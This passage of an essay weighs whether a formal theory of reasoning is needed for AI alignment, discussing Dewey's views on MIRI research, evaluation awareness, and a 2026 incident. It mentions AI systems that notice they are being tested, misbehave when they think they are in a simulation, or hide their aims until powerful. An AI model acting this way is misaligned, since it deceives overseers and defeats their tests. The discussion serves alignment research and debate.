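Capable agents have been built without the theory, so it isn't necessary for building them. Both views in the table allow for this, and for better scores on alignment tests. The theory's lack of practical uses counts somewhat against the theory view, though its defenders can always answer that the theory isn't finished. That answer is reasonable for now because few people have worked on the theory, but it gets weaker each year that trained systems improve without any contribution from it.

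Evaluation awareness favours the theory view more than any other observation. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant described a system that watches for the end of training, years before models routinely remarked that they were being tested. However, that part of their argument rests on how training searches for high scores, and doesn't require solving the problems of self-reference. Anthropic's researchers also measured the awareness with tools for looking inside a model, which came from experiments on neural networks. An engineer can fairly say that ordinary methods found the problem and may also fix it.

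Dewey suggested that if a lack of basic understanding exposes AI systems to many unexpected failures, some should appear early, in systems that are not yet very dangerous, and researchers could notice that a better theory of reasoning would have helped. The 2026 incident is the sort of early failure he had in mind. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude from it that evaluators should take bad behaviour seriously even when the model believed it was in a simulation. The case for needing a theory would be much stronger if failures of this kind kept recurring after developers had trained against them, and a theorem explained why. It would be weaker if developers could show that models behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them.

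Dewey made an exception for a system that conceals its aims until it is powerful, since that failure would give no early warning. The two sides can't wait for evidence about such a system and have to act on their estimates. Although his own estimate was 10%, Dewey didn't dismiss MIRI's research. He thought Open Philanthropy should support enough of it to find out whether he was wrong, because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it.
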